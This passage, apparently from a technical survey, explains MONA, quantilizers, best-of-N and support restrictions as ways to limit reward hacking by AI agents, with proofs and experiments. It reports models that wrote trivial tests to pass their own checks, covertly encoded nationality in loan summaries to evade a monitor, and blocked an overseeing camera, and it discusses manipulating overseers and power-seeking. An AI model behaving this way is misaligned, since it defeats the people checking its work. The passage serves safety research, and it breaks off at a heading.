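To train a network this way, Farquhar and colleagues let it complete whole tasks, then split each recorded task into single steps. They add the overseer's approval to each step's reward and train on every step as if it were a complete task. An exchange of 20 emails becomes 20 separate training examples. If the last email brings in a large payment, training makes that email more likely in that situation but does not credit the other 19 with the payment.

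MONA targets *multi-step reward hacking*, which takes at least two steps, none of them sufficient alone, such as asking for the login and then exploiting it. It does not prevent hacks that need only one step, such as telling a client a flattering falsehood that earns a good rating. The developer therefore has to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge. If a single step could include both requesting the login and approving the invoices, the whole scheme would be a one-step hack.

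### What the training gives the AI a reason to control

Farquhar and colleagues make the claim precise with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows link a decision to the things it affects. An AI has a *control incentive* over a variable if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that variable, to something that training maximizes.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the next state and, through it, every later state. Each state affects a reward that training maximizes, so the AI has a control incentive over every later state and reward. Under MONA, training on an action maximizes only the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. The AI then provably has a control incentive over that reward, the approval and the immediate state, but not over any later state or reward.

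So in the payment example, the assistant has no incentive to ask for a login in order to collect 10 later. But it has an incentive to make the request look useful to the overseer, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it could do so by misleading the overseer.

The proof depends on a diagram in which no arrow runs from later events to the approval. If the overseer waits to see how the task turns out before rating the first action, later events do affect the approval. The AI can then gain by manipulating what the overseer will see, even though training still handles each action separately.

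Removing an incentive also doesn't guarantee good behavior. The overseer might approve the login request for an innocent reason, such as checking whether a payment has arrived. The assistant would then be one step away from a reward of 10. Farquhar and colleagues call this finding the setup for a hack "by accident". They expect it to be much less dangerous than searching for a hack, because elaborate hacks are hard to find by luck. They add that a model might also pursue hacks because of a "character" it acquired elsewhere in training.

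### When MONA is one improvement step

The connection to Q^β appears when the approval equals the value of letting the demonstrator continue. In that case,

r(s, a) + γE[V^β(s′)] = Q^β(s, a)

MONA then chooses the action with the highest Q^β, which is one greedy improvement step. The policy improvement theorem guarantees that the resulting policy does at least as well as the demonstrator on the measured reward. Farquhar and colleagues therefore describe MONA as a one-step improvement over an expert and perfect imitation as a "0-step" improvement.

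But the same formula can produce any number of improvement steps. If the approval equals the value of continuing with the once-improved assistant, MONA takes a second step. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if the approval equals the value of continuing with the best policy for the measured reward, MONA finds that policy. In the payment example, that policy exploits the login, so the assistant would ask for the login.

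How long a rewarded plan can be therefore depends on what the overseer expects to happen next and whether the overseer would consider it good. Training each action separately doesn't limit the plan's length.

### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, giving both methods the same rewards. Two of the tasks used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. On those two, the methods differed only in whether the reward for the second step affected training on the first.

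In the programming task, the model wrote ten tests for a short program and then wrote the program. A separate copy of Gemini scored the tests for correctness, but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. The program's score was the share of the model's own tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at such problems for training to improve it.

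After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had learned to write trivial tests. For a problem that required sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. It later settled on repeating one test and returning a constant. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did much better on thorough tests kept out of training, and this held across ten runs of each method.

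The length penalty probably strengthened the hack, since returning the input takes fewer characters than sorting it. It also discouraged writing a program that recognizes each test and returns the stored answer, a hack that MONA can't prevent.

The loan task tested whether a model would hide information from a monitor. The model summarized an invented loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The model received +1 for matching that decision and −1 otherwise, so a model that used only cash flow could average 0.4.

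Ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded that level while almost never triggering the monitor. To find out how, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The model's reward fell sharply, so its decisions must have depended on nationality, which the summaries covertly conveyed. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as cash flow allowed, and changing the nationality made little difference.

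One run accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and ordinary reinforcement learning still produced covert summaries. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began, so the monitor's score seems to have had little effect in either version. The loan experiment is good evidence that cutting off later rewards removes an incentive, but weak evidence that approval can teach a model to plan well.

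The third task was the camera grid from the previous section, where agents with longer planning horizons learned to block the camera. Farquhar and colleagues also initialized a neural network with a policy that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA removed this behavior in about as many steps as it took to learn the intended behavior from scratch. This helps to rule out the explanation that MONA works only because its agents never find the hack.

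Agents trained without any approval needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all, but they hacked less than agents trained with very inaccurate approval. In this grid, the short horizon protected against hacking, and the approval let agents complete the task without a longer horizon.

### When a frozen model finishes the task

The most important negative result concerns approval based on actual outcomes. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a frozen model, one that training no longer changes, which made the decision. The reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The model writing the summaries could no longer coordinate with its own later choices.

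Reward hacking returned anyway. The summaries began to influence the frozen model differently depending on nationality, so the model used that information without recognizing it. As before, changing the nationality in the applications reduced the reward.

This approval is the same kind of score as Q^β, except that the frozen model takes the demonstrator's place. One improvement step over human behavior therefore has the same weakness if people can be led into finishing a hack.

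A further test suggests that a single improvement step over the original model could in principle have found the original hack as it appeared early in training, but that the later version depended on improving both how the model wrote summaries and how it read them. The researchers took summaries from different points in ordinary training and compared the model's own decisions with a frozen model's decisions on the same summaries. Early in training, the frozen model did almost as well, so the hack mostly exploited how an untrained model reads a summary. Later, the trained model did much better because it had learned to write and read the summaries in a coordinated way.

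### Six ways to produce approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct the approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. The table also gives the value each one estimates, assuming the overseer acts much like the demonstrator.

| How the approval is produced | Value it estimates | Uses an observed outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer predicts finishing the task personally | Q^β | No |
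| Overseer predicts how useful the action is if the AI continues | Q^π, as far as the overseer can foresee | No |
| A stronger predictor makes either forecast | Q^β or Q^π | No |
| Overseer actually finishes the task | Q^β | Yes, simulated or real |
| AI finishes the task in a simulator | Q^π | Yes, simulated |
| AI finishes the task in the real environment | Q^π | Yes, real |

An overseer who has to imagine finishing the task themselves will reject good plans that are too difficult for them to carry out. Judging whether a plan would help is usually easier than executing it, so Farquhar and colleagues expect it will often be better for the overseer to assume that the AI will continue the task. They describe the scores in their two language-model tasks as approval of this kind.

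A stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market (where people bet on outcomes), could recognize more good plans. But it could also predict that a hack will succeed without the overseer learning that it is a hack. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden information in a summary and correctly bet on a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the traders expected a high reward.

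Q^β appears in the table both as a prediction and as a measured result, and the two can differ greatly. For example, an overseer who finishes the task many times will measure an average reward of 2 for sending the login form that approves the invoices by default. An overseer who only predicts the reward, and misses the default setting, will still expect 0.1, so the assistant gets no credit for the trick.

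The offline critics in earlier sections also estimate Q^β from measured results. One advantage of their records over live attempts is that the people in them were not responding to an AI trained to influence them. But the records can include schemes that people completed unknowingly.

When the AI finishes the task in a simulator, approval rewards almost everything that ordinary reinforcement learning would, except hacks that depend on something the simulator leaves out. If the AI instead finishes the task in the real environment and the overseer bases approval on the final reward, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

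### A learned overseer

A real system would probably need a model to supply most of the approval. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, began to test this in the camera grid. In the data that Farquhar and colleagues had released for their neural networks, ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera and collected the extra reward in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. MONA with ideal approval, calculated from a policy that behaves as intended, blocked the camera and collected the extra reward in 0% of cases and behaved as intended in 99.9%. These figures come from the original training runs, so they confirm what the released data contain but don't independently replicate the result.

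Heath then replaced the ideal approval with two simple classifiers trained on sampled situations and actions. One estimated the probability of intended behavior and the other the probability of hacking, and the approval was the difference between them. The best run had no observed hacking, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. In most of the remaining cases, the agent presumably failed the task.

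These results are weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. Heath used between 768 and 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. More training might have produced competence, hacking or both. The classifiers also needed examples of the hack to learn from, whereas a main attraction of MONA is that the overseer doesn't have to know what the hacks are.

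### Objections to short-sighted training

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued against this kind of training in 2020, and Farquhar and colleagues cite his criticism. One of his objections is that rating an action in advance is much harder than recognizing a good result. A translator can easily tell whether a client renewed a contract, but may not be able to tell which sentence in an email will persuade the client to renew. The developers of AlphaGo, a program that defeated a leading Go player in 2016, only had to specify what counts as winning. Judging every move would have been far harder.

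Farquhar and colleagues largely accept this drawback. One of AlphaGo's winning moves initially looked like a blunder to top players, and they think an agent trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning it. They proposed MONA for systems much more capable than those of 2025, and recommended better monitoring for the 2025 systems. They also warn that ordinary reinforcement learning against a weak monitor can teach a model to avoid detection, so MONA may be worth using earlier, despite its drawback, where even a few hidden failures would be unacceptable.

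Another objection is that approval and reward are mathematically interchangeable. For any approval function M(s, a), consider the reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning on R has the same best policy as short-sighted training on M. In the payment example with p at 0.01 and no discounting, M is 0.1 for setting up and 10 for exploiting. The equivalent reward for setting up is 0.1 − 10 = −9.9. The later 10 brings the total back to 0.1, so an AI that plans over both decisions still prefers to answer the question for a reward of 1.

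The algebra is correct, but it assumes an approval function already exists. In practice, the choice between scoring outcomes and scoring actions depends on which people can do more reliably and what happens when they make mistakes. A small omission in a reward, such as failing to count the harm to clients, can make a long and damaging scheme the best policy, while a mistaken approval usually makes only the misjudged action more likely. This protection is weaker when the mistakes share a cause, because an overseer who approves of anything likely to bring in money might approve every step of the same scheme.

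Ngo also doubted that short-sighted training prevents manipulation, because any foresight good enough to train a highly capable AI also exposes the overseer to manipulation. Suppose an AI writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and the overseer has to predict the rest of the book to judge the opening. If the planned chapters contain persuasive propaganda, an overseer who predicts them in detail may be persuaded by it and rate the opening higher. An overseer who can't predict them in that much detail may also be unable to recognize the start of an excellent novel.

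One reply is that people don't judge actions only by forecasting their results. A translator can decide not to read a client's private files because it would be a breach of trust, without working out the consequences. Another reply is that the overseer might be more capable than the AI, for example with help from copies of the AI, as in iterated amplification. These replies seem strongest for actions that break familiar rules, and weaker for a new scientific or business strategy, whose value depends almost entirely on its consequences.

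An AI trained on immediate scores may still learn to predict long-term consequences. To predict whether an overseer will approve of the first step in a long project, it may have to work out how the project would unfold. It could then use the same ability to pursue some other aim. Neither the control-incentive theorem nor the experiments rule this out.

A powerful AI might consider millions of plans, far more than people could rate, so developers would need a learned substitute for the overseer. The substitute's mistakes would matter most for unusual plans, where there would be the least evidence. Even a perfect copy of today's overseer would struggle to rate ideas the overseer doesn't understand. If the assistant invented a new kind of contract, for example, a faithful model of the translator would have no sound basis for rating it.

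Human pride gives some reason for optimism about this approach. A person who values honesty because an admired teacher did will often refuse to trick that teacher into thinking them honest, even when sure the trick would work. They imagine what the teacher would think of the trick, rather than what the teacher would say after being fooled by it. So another person's present judgement can sometimes guide a capable planner, although nobody yet knows how to train this reliably into an AI.

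## How much harm a wrong evaluator can do in one step

Critics and overseers both make mistakes, and a developer usually can't predict which actions they will overrate, but can still limit the resulting harm. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, proposed a rule called the *quantilizer*, which chooses at random from the top-scored fraction q of human actions. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. When q is 0.1, the quantilizer is the top-tenth rule from the client's delivery question example.

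### Why the harm is at most 1/q times the human's

Let c(a) be the harm that action a does and the evaluator fails to count. Harm is zero or positive. The quantilizer divides the human probability of each action in the top fraction by q, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Actions below the cutoff get zero, and an action that straddles it gets something in between. So for every action,

π_q(a|s) ≤ β(a|s)/q

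Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over the actions gives

Σ π_q(a|s) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ β(a|s) c(a)

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the translator's. This bound holds for any evaluator, even one that scores actions at random or scores harmful actions higher.

The quantilizer is also the best rule of its kind when the harm is unknown. Suppose the developer knows only that the translator's expected uncounted harm is at most k per decision. For any policy π, let M be the largest value of π(a|s)/β(a|s), the ratio of the policy's probability of taking an action to the translator's. In the worst case, all the harm comes from the action with the largest ratio. That action's harm can be as large as k/β(a|s), which makes the translator's expected harm k and the policy's Mk. If the policy takes an action the translator never takes, its expected harm has no limit,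 because that action's harm doesn't affect the translator's average.

To limit the worst case to k/q, a developer has to keep M at or below 1/q. To get the highest score under that limit, the developer gives the top-scored action as much probability as the limit allows, then does the same for the next one, until the probabilities add up to 1. The resulting policy is a quantilizer. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves both results and credits them to Taylor.

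The guaranteed value of a decision is its expected score minus k/q, so the best q depends on k, the amount of uncounted harm people already do. The table uses the scores from the delivery question: 0 for the usual timetable, 1 for an early finish and 10 for an overnight promise.

| q | Expected score | Guaranteed value, k = 0.05 | k = 0.2 | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.19 | −0.11 |
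| 0.3 | 1.30 | 1.13 | 0.63 | −0.37 |
| 0.1 | 1.90 | 1.40 | −0.10 | −3.10 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 5 | −10 | −40 |

If the translator does very little uncounted harm, strong selection gives the best guarantee. At k = 0.2 the best of these settings is 0.3, and at k = 0.5 the assistant should copy the translator.

Carey shows that the guarantee depends on the uncounted effects being mostly bad. Suppose the usual timetable has an uncounted benefit of 1, because clients come to trust it, and an overnight promise has an uncounted harm of 70. The translator's uncounted effects then average zero. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 never gives the usual timetable and promises overnight delivery a tenth of the time, so its uncounted effects average −7. If uncounted benefits have no upper limit but uncounted harms do, either imitation or full optimization gives a better guarantee than anything in between. If neither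 has a limit, only exact imitation gives any guarantee.

### The same bound for other rules

The proof works for any rule that makes no action more than M times as likely as the human does, for some known M. The rule's expected harm is then at most M times the human's. Filtered imitation is a quantilizer whose q is the share of human actions that pass the filter. That share was 0.3 in the delivery example, so M is 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

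For best-of-N, M is at most N. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes the rule using each action's rank u, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. When there are very many possible actions, best-of-N multiplies the human probability at rank u by Nuᴺ⁻¹, which reaches N only at u = 1. Best-of-N therefore has the same guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 1/N, but it leaves some probability on actions below the top 1/N. In the delivery example, best-of-10 has an expected score of 1.83, compared with 1.90 for sampling from the top tenth. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends best-of-N as a simpler method that is almost as good. Building the bound into a trained model is harder, and training a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a comment in the newsletter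 of Forethought, a research organization.

Exponential weighting multiplies each human probability by exp(hA(s, a))/Z(s). Since Z(s) is an average of the weights, it is at least as large as the smallest one, so

M ≤ exp(h × range of scores)

The advantages average zero under the human policy, so Z(s) is at least 1, and using the largest advantage instead of the range gives a tighter limit. At h = 0.5 in the delivery example, the range gives a limit of 148 and the largest advantage gives 122, while the actual ratio is 56. If the critic scores the overnight promise 100 instead of 10, the range-based limit exceeds 10²¹ and is useless. The actual ratio can't exceed 100, because the promise has a human probability of 0.01, but this cap doesn't prevent harm if the promise itself is harmful.

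Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, propose a rule that grows more slowly. It multiplies each human probability by (score − λ)/κ, or by zero if that is negative. The developer sets κ, which controls caution, and λ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. For this rule,

M ≤ 1 + (largest advantage)/κ

When κ is 2 (h = 0.5), an overnight promise becomes at most 5.8 times as likely, and its probability is 0.058 instead of 0.56.

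### One decision, many decisions and whole plans

Suppose that in every situation the assistant reaches, a person would cause a disaster once in a million decisions. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cause one up to 100 times as often, or once in 10,000 decisions. At that worst-case rate, 10,000 decisions would lead to one disaster on average, with a 63% chance of at least one if the decisions are independent. A person making the same number of decisions would have about a 1% chance of causing one.

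A developer could instead apply the rule once to a whole plan, by ranking complete records of people doing a task and choosing from the top 1%. For a disaster that takes a single decision, this gives no better limit. The person's expected number of disasters over 10,000 decisions is 0.01, and multiplying that by 100 gives a limit of one expected disaster, the same as for separate decisions. But the developer needs to know less to use the whole-plan limit, since it depends only on how people's plans turn out. The limit for separate decisions requires the human rate to be low in every situation the assistant reaches, including ones that people rarely get into.

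When a disaster takes several unusual decisions, choosing among whole plans limits its probability far more than choosing each action separately. In the five-email scheme, suppose the translator would send each email with probability 1 in 1,000 once the earlier ones had gone out, so the translator's chance of completing the scheme is 10⁻¹⁵. Choosing among whole plans with q at 0.01 raises this to at most 10⁻¹³. Choosing each email separately with the same q can raise each probability to 1 in 10, and the chance of completing the scheme to 10⁻⁵, ten billion times the translator's. This limit holds whether or not the evaluator gives the early emails credit for the outcome. Scoring with Q^β usually wouldn't give them this credit, which provides some separate protection.

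Selecting among whole plans is safer than selecting at each decision because it selects less strongly. Suppose a task takes 20 decisions and the translator makes the best choice at each with probability one half. The top 1% of the translator's plans average 15.7 best choices, compared with 10 across all plans. A quantilizer that keeps the top half of actions at each decision makes all 20 best choices, but it makes that plan about a million times as likely as it was under the translator.

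Taylor found, as MIRI notes, that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* treats choosing a policy for a whole multi-step task as one decision, and assumes that the uncounted harm adds up from penalties along the way, as rewards do. Under that assumption, the best policy can depend on the current situation alone, and computing it is about as easy as computing the policy with the highest reward. The assumption leaves out harms that arise only from a combination of actions, such as the harm from the five emails.

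### Where the bound gives little protection

A quantilizer can take a harmful action up to 1/q times as often as people do. If the translator forwards confidential files once in 100 decisions, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 could do it every time. A developer can start from more careful people or raise q, but has to know the human rate to choose q well. Even three million recorded decisions without a disaster would only show, with 95% confidence, that the disaster rate is below about one in a million. The assistant also samples from a learned copy of the translator, so it can multiply the rate of any harmful habits the copy adds.

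Harmful actions may be concentrated at the top of the ranking, as they are in reward hacking. The theorem covers this case, in which harm reaches the limit of 1/q times the human level. The discussion of *Explained simply quantilizers* includes a suggestion to skip the very top and choose from, say, the 85th to the 95th percentile. This has the same worst-case limit as choosing from the top tenth, because both make the actions they keep ten times as likely. It does better if the harmful actions are at the very top, but otherwise it gives up the best actions. In the delivery example, it would remove every overnight promise, whether or not the translator could keep it.

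### Whether quantilizers seek power

MIRI argues that a quantilizer is less likely than a maximizer to seize resources, or to hand its decisions over to a maximizer, if people rarely do these things. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove a result that seems to conflict with this. In their Pac-Man example, going left leads to a ghost and immediate death, while going right leads to either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the scores 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, and a maximizer goes right under four of them. Staying alive keeps more outcomes available, so more assignments of scores favor it. The same applies to gaining money or access.

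Turner and Tadepalli show that this tendency holds even without maximization, including for best-of-N, exponential weighting and quantilizers. Specifically, if one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, at least n times as many rearrangements of the scores make these methods more likely to pick from the larger set as make them more likely to pick from the smaller one.

Their quantilizer, however, starts from a policy that chooses evenly among all the options. Starting from human behavior instead makes a large difference. Suppose people stay within the access they were given 99.9% of the time, and the other 0.1% covers every way of gaining more. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 then gains more access at most 10% of the time, however the scores are rearranged. In Turner and Tadepalli's terms, the scores cannot *retarget* it from staying within its access to gaining more. They list decision-makers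 of this kind among the cases where their results don't apply.

This reply is convincing for kinds of power that people almost never seek, but it doesn't cover the ordinary resource-gathering that people do often, such as buying a client database. It also covers only a single decision, and something with a 10% chance per decision is likely to happen at least once over a working week.

### Heavy-tailed errors

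Many developers limit the KL divergence from human behavior instead of the largest probability ratio. KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small while a very rare action becomes much more likely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL limit can be useless when the evaluator's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error grows. The paper proves that if scores under the original policy are heavy-tailed, other policies can have arbitrarily high average scores with arbitrarily small KL divergence from it.

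For example, suppose the probability of a score above t is 1/t², so scores above one million have a probability of 10⁻¹². A policy that raises this probability to 10⁻⁵ increases the average score by at least 10, and its KL divergence from the original policy is about 0.00015 nats. If the probability of a score above t were e⁻ᵗ instead, which is not heavy-tailed, raising the probability of scores above one million to 10⁻⁵ would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats. If the extreme scores are errors, the higher average in the heavy-tailed case reflects no real improvement, and the policy is still almost identical to the original as measured by KL divergence.

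This policy makes the extreme scores ten million times as likely, so a limit on the probability ratio rules it out. But heavy tails can still make a quantilizer useless. Kwa and colleagues also study choosing at random among actions that score above a threshold, which is what a quantilizer does. They assume that the errors are independent of an action's true value and have much heavier tails than the true values. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the chosen actions falls back to that of the original policy, because nearly all the highest scores are errors. If the errors are independent but have light enough tails, and true value has no upper limit, the average rises without limit.

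Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts written by a language model, and the scores were roughly bell-shaped, which suggests light tails. They also searched for word sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would have gained only about 0.026 in average score while diverging from the original policy by 13.35 nats. These results are reassuring about those two models, but a distribution of scores is indirect evidence about errors. Capping the scores avoids the problem as Kwa and colleagues describe it, although a capped score can still be wrong.

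### Tests with imperfect evaluators

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of people playing. Carey ranked whole recordings by measured reward and trained a network to copy the top fraction. In each task, the measured reward differed from what the designer wanted. In Hopper, a one-legged robot earned measured reward for leaning forward at the ankle, while its true score depended on moving forward and staying up. In Video Pinball, the hidden harm was trapping the ball between two bumpers, which earns points indefinitely.

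Full optimization exploited the measured reward in all three tasks and ended with a lower true score than the quantilizers. Compared with plain imitation, keeping the top 1% did substantially better in Hopper, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. The theorem applied only to Video Pinball, where hidden effects could only be bad. It also assumes exact sampling, but the top 1% of the 3,835 Hopper recordings is only about 38, so the network's errors may have mattered as much as q.

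Far more evidence exists about best-of-N, which developers often use to choose among N answers from a language model. The whole answer counts as one action, and a reward model trained on preferences between answers scores it. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used one reward model as the "gold" standard of quality and trained others to imitate its preferences. As N increased, the gold score of answers selected with an imitation first rose and then fell.

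Suppose an evaluator ranks answers from 0 to 1, and each answer's true value equals its rank, except that the top 1% are worthless and rank highly by mistake. The average true value is 0.49 with no selection. Choosing the highest-ranked of N answers raises the average to a peak of 0.81 with N near 10, but it falls to 0.36 at N = 100, worse than no selection, and to almost zero at N = 1,000.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that under best-of-N the average true value changes direction at most once as N grows, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They repeated the gold-standard experiment with 12,600 answers to each of 800 questions. Their small reward models were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs, some with 25% of the labels corrupted. Where selection helped at first and then hurt, they could find the best N, but they needed gold scores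 for a sample of answers. Huang and colleagues point out that a developer may not be able to find the best N in practice, particularly for each question separately.

Huang and colleagues also connect the decline to the size of the reward model's errors. If ε² is the average squared error on the original model's answers, then the average error on the answers that best-of-N selects is at most

√(N × ε²)

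The average error is limited because the probability ratio is at most N. With ε at 0.1 and N at 100, the average error could be as large as 1. In some constructed cases, the loss does grow about as fast as the limit allows. The limit is useless if errors are so heavy-tailed that their average square is infinite.

They then tested the language model Phi-3-Mini on grade-school math problems with four reward models. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy for best-of-N with N = 8,192 and for their more cautious rule.

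| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-8,192 | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

With the weakest reward model, selecting the best of 8,192 answers was worse than taking one at random. With the two largest, it still helped, and the cautious rule made little difference. The comparison somewhat favors the cautious rule, because Huang and colleagues report its results at the best value of κ but kept N fixed. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes another pessimistic version of best-of-N and reports that combining several reward models reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it.

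The losses in these experiments are far below the theoretical worst case. Best-of-8,192 can make an answer up to 8,192 times as likely, but it lowered accuracy by only a few percent, partly because the worst possible outcome was a wrong answer to a math problem. The experiments provide good evidence that a better evaluator allows stronger selection, but almost none about disasters that people cause once in a million decisions. Even if selection made such a disaster thousands of times as likely, it would barely change the average accuracy that these experiments measure.

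## Keeping the AI to actions a human might take

Quantilizers limit how much more often an assistant takes an action than people do. A *support restriction* requires only that the translator might take the action at all:

π(a|s) = 0 whenever β(a|s) ≤ ε

Here ε is a small threshold. The assistant may take any action above it with any probability.

In the delivery question, the translator promises overnight work 1% of the time. With ε at 0.005, the assistant could make that promise every time. Its frequencies would then differ greatly from the translator's, with a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, but it would still be taking an action the translator sometimes takes. With ε at 0.05, the restriction rules the promise out.

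A positive threshold still limits the harm from a wrong evaluator. The assistant can take an allowed action at most 1/ε times as often as the translator does, which gives the same limit on expected harm as a quantilizer with q = ε. The limit disappears as ε approaches zero.

An assistant can stay close to the translator's frequencies and still take actions outside the support. Cohen and colleagues prove that if a developer limits the total probability that can move between actions, only the actions with the highest estimated value gain probability, and these could be actions no person takes. A KL limit excludes such actions because the divergence is infinite if the policy gives any probability to an action with zero human probability.

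### How offline methods enforce it

Offline RL researchers adopted support restrictions because the critic's estimates are unreliable for unfamiliar actions. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) trained two copies of an algorithm on the same stream of data, but only one of them controlled the simulated robot. The other did much worse in every trial because its policy chose actions that the data barely covered, and no new experience corrected the critic's estimates of their value.

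Their method, BCQ, trains a generative model to propose actions like the recorded ones. It draws n proposals, adjusts each by at most Φ, and takes the one the critic scores highest. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, this is behavior cloning. As both settings grow, it approaches unrestricted Q-learning. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that a simplified version, which uses only recorded actions, does at least as well as the demonstrator from any recorded situation. The proof assumes that actions have predictable effects and that the record continues from every situation it contains, unless the task ends there.

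BCQ takes many improvement steps, so restricting actions is a separate choice from stopping after one step. BEAR, introduced in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019), also takes many steps. It restricts the policy to actions the demonstrator might take, without requiring the policy to take them as often as the demonstrator does. The paper gives the example of a demonstrator who acts almost at random. A policy that has to stay close to this demonstrator must also act almost at random, even if it is clear from the data which actions work. Under BEAR's restriction, the policy can take the best action every time.

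They also derive an upper limit on how far the learned policy falls short of the best one. The first part is the critic's error multiplied by a measure of how far the allowed policies can stray from recorded situations, and the second is the loss from excluding good actions. Lowering ε increases the first part and reduces the second.

BEAR enforces the restriction approximately, by comparing about four or five of the policy's actions with a similar number of recorded ones. This comparison detects actions from a different region but is less sensitive to differences in how often each action is taken. On recordings from half-trained controllers, BEAR clearly outperformed BCQ. Kumar and colleagues also tried replacing the comparison with a KL limit. Even with the limit tuned by hand, this version did worse than BEAR on those recordings, although it did well on some tasks with optimal data.

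This is good evidence that matching a mediocre demonstrator's frequencies holds a learner back. The evidence is weaker for a competent translator, whose habits may reflect risks that the critic hasn't learned.

Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a closeness limit also caps the measured reward a policy can earn. The cap matters only when the limit is very tight, because with γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the cap exceeds the highest possible return once the KL limit passes 0.005 nats. BEAR's experiments therefore support the case better than this theorem does.

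Mao and colleagues divide newer support methods into two groups. Some estimate how likely the demonstrator was to take each action and keep the policy away from unlikely ones. Others work like BCQ but propose actions using newer models, such as diffusion models. Both depend on an accurate model of the demonstrator, which is hard to learn from varied data. Their own method doesn't need such a model because it allows any action within a certain distance of a recorded one. It allows a larger distance around actions with low advantages, to search for something better. This makes sense for a robot arm, where using slightly more force is usually a similar action. But in an email, an edit as small as changing one digit of a bank account number could send a payment to a stranger.

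### Errors, malice and unlikely sequences

A support restriction allows an assistant to do routinely anything that people do occasionally. The translator sometimes sends a draft to the wrong client, and an office's pooled record might include an employee who padded invoices. If the critic overrates padded invoices and the threshold ε is below their frequency, the assistant may pad every invoice. Raising ε would exclude rare misconduct but also rare good ideas, because frequency alone can't distinguish them.

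The threshold also depends on how finely the developer divides actions. Almost every exact 100-word email has a tiny probability, so a threshold on exact wording would exclude ordinary messages. Grouping emails by type avoids this, but "send an invoice" includes both honest and padded invoices.

Sequences are a harder problem. Suppose the assistant makes twenty decisions, and at each one the translator would choose a certain unusual option 1% of the time. Every option passes a threshold of 0.005. An assistant that chooses the unusual option every time follows a path that the translator would follow with probability

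0.01²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰

The steps might include asking for a login, changing a payment address and turning off a notification, each of which has innocent uses. No record could show where the whole path leads. This problem appears in BEAR's theory, where the error limit depends inversely on how often the demonstrator visits the rarest situation that allowed actions can reach. If that situation is at the end of this path, the limit is too large to guarantee anything.

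Applying a threshold to the whole sequence doesn't work either, because ordinary sequences are also improbable. If the translator chooses evenly between two normal replies at each of twenty decisions, every sequence has a probability of about one in a million.

A limit on the total KL divergence handles this better. Always taking a 1% option adds 4.6 nats per decision, or 92 nats over the twenty decisions, while choosing between the normal replies as the translator does adds nothing. A total limit of 20 nats would allow only four of the unusual choices. The limit has to cover the whole run, since a limit of 5 nats per decision would allow all twenty.

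### When the copy is unsure what a person would do

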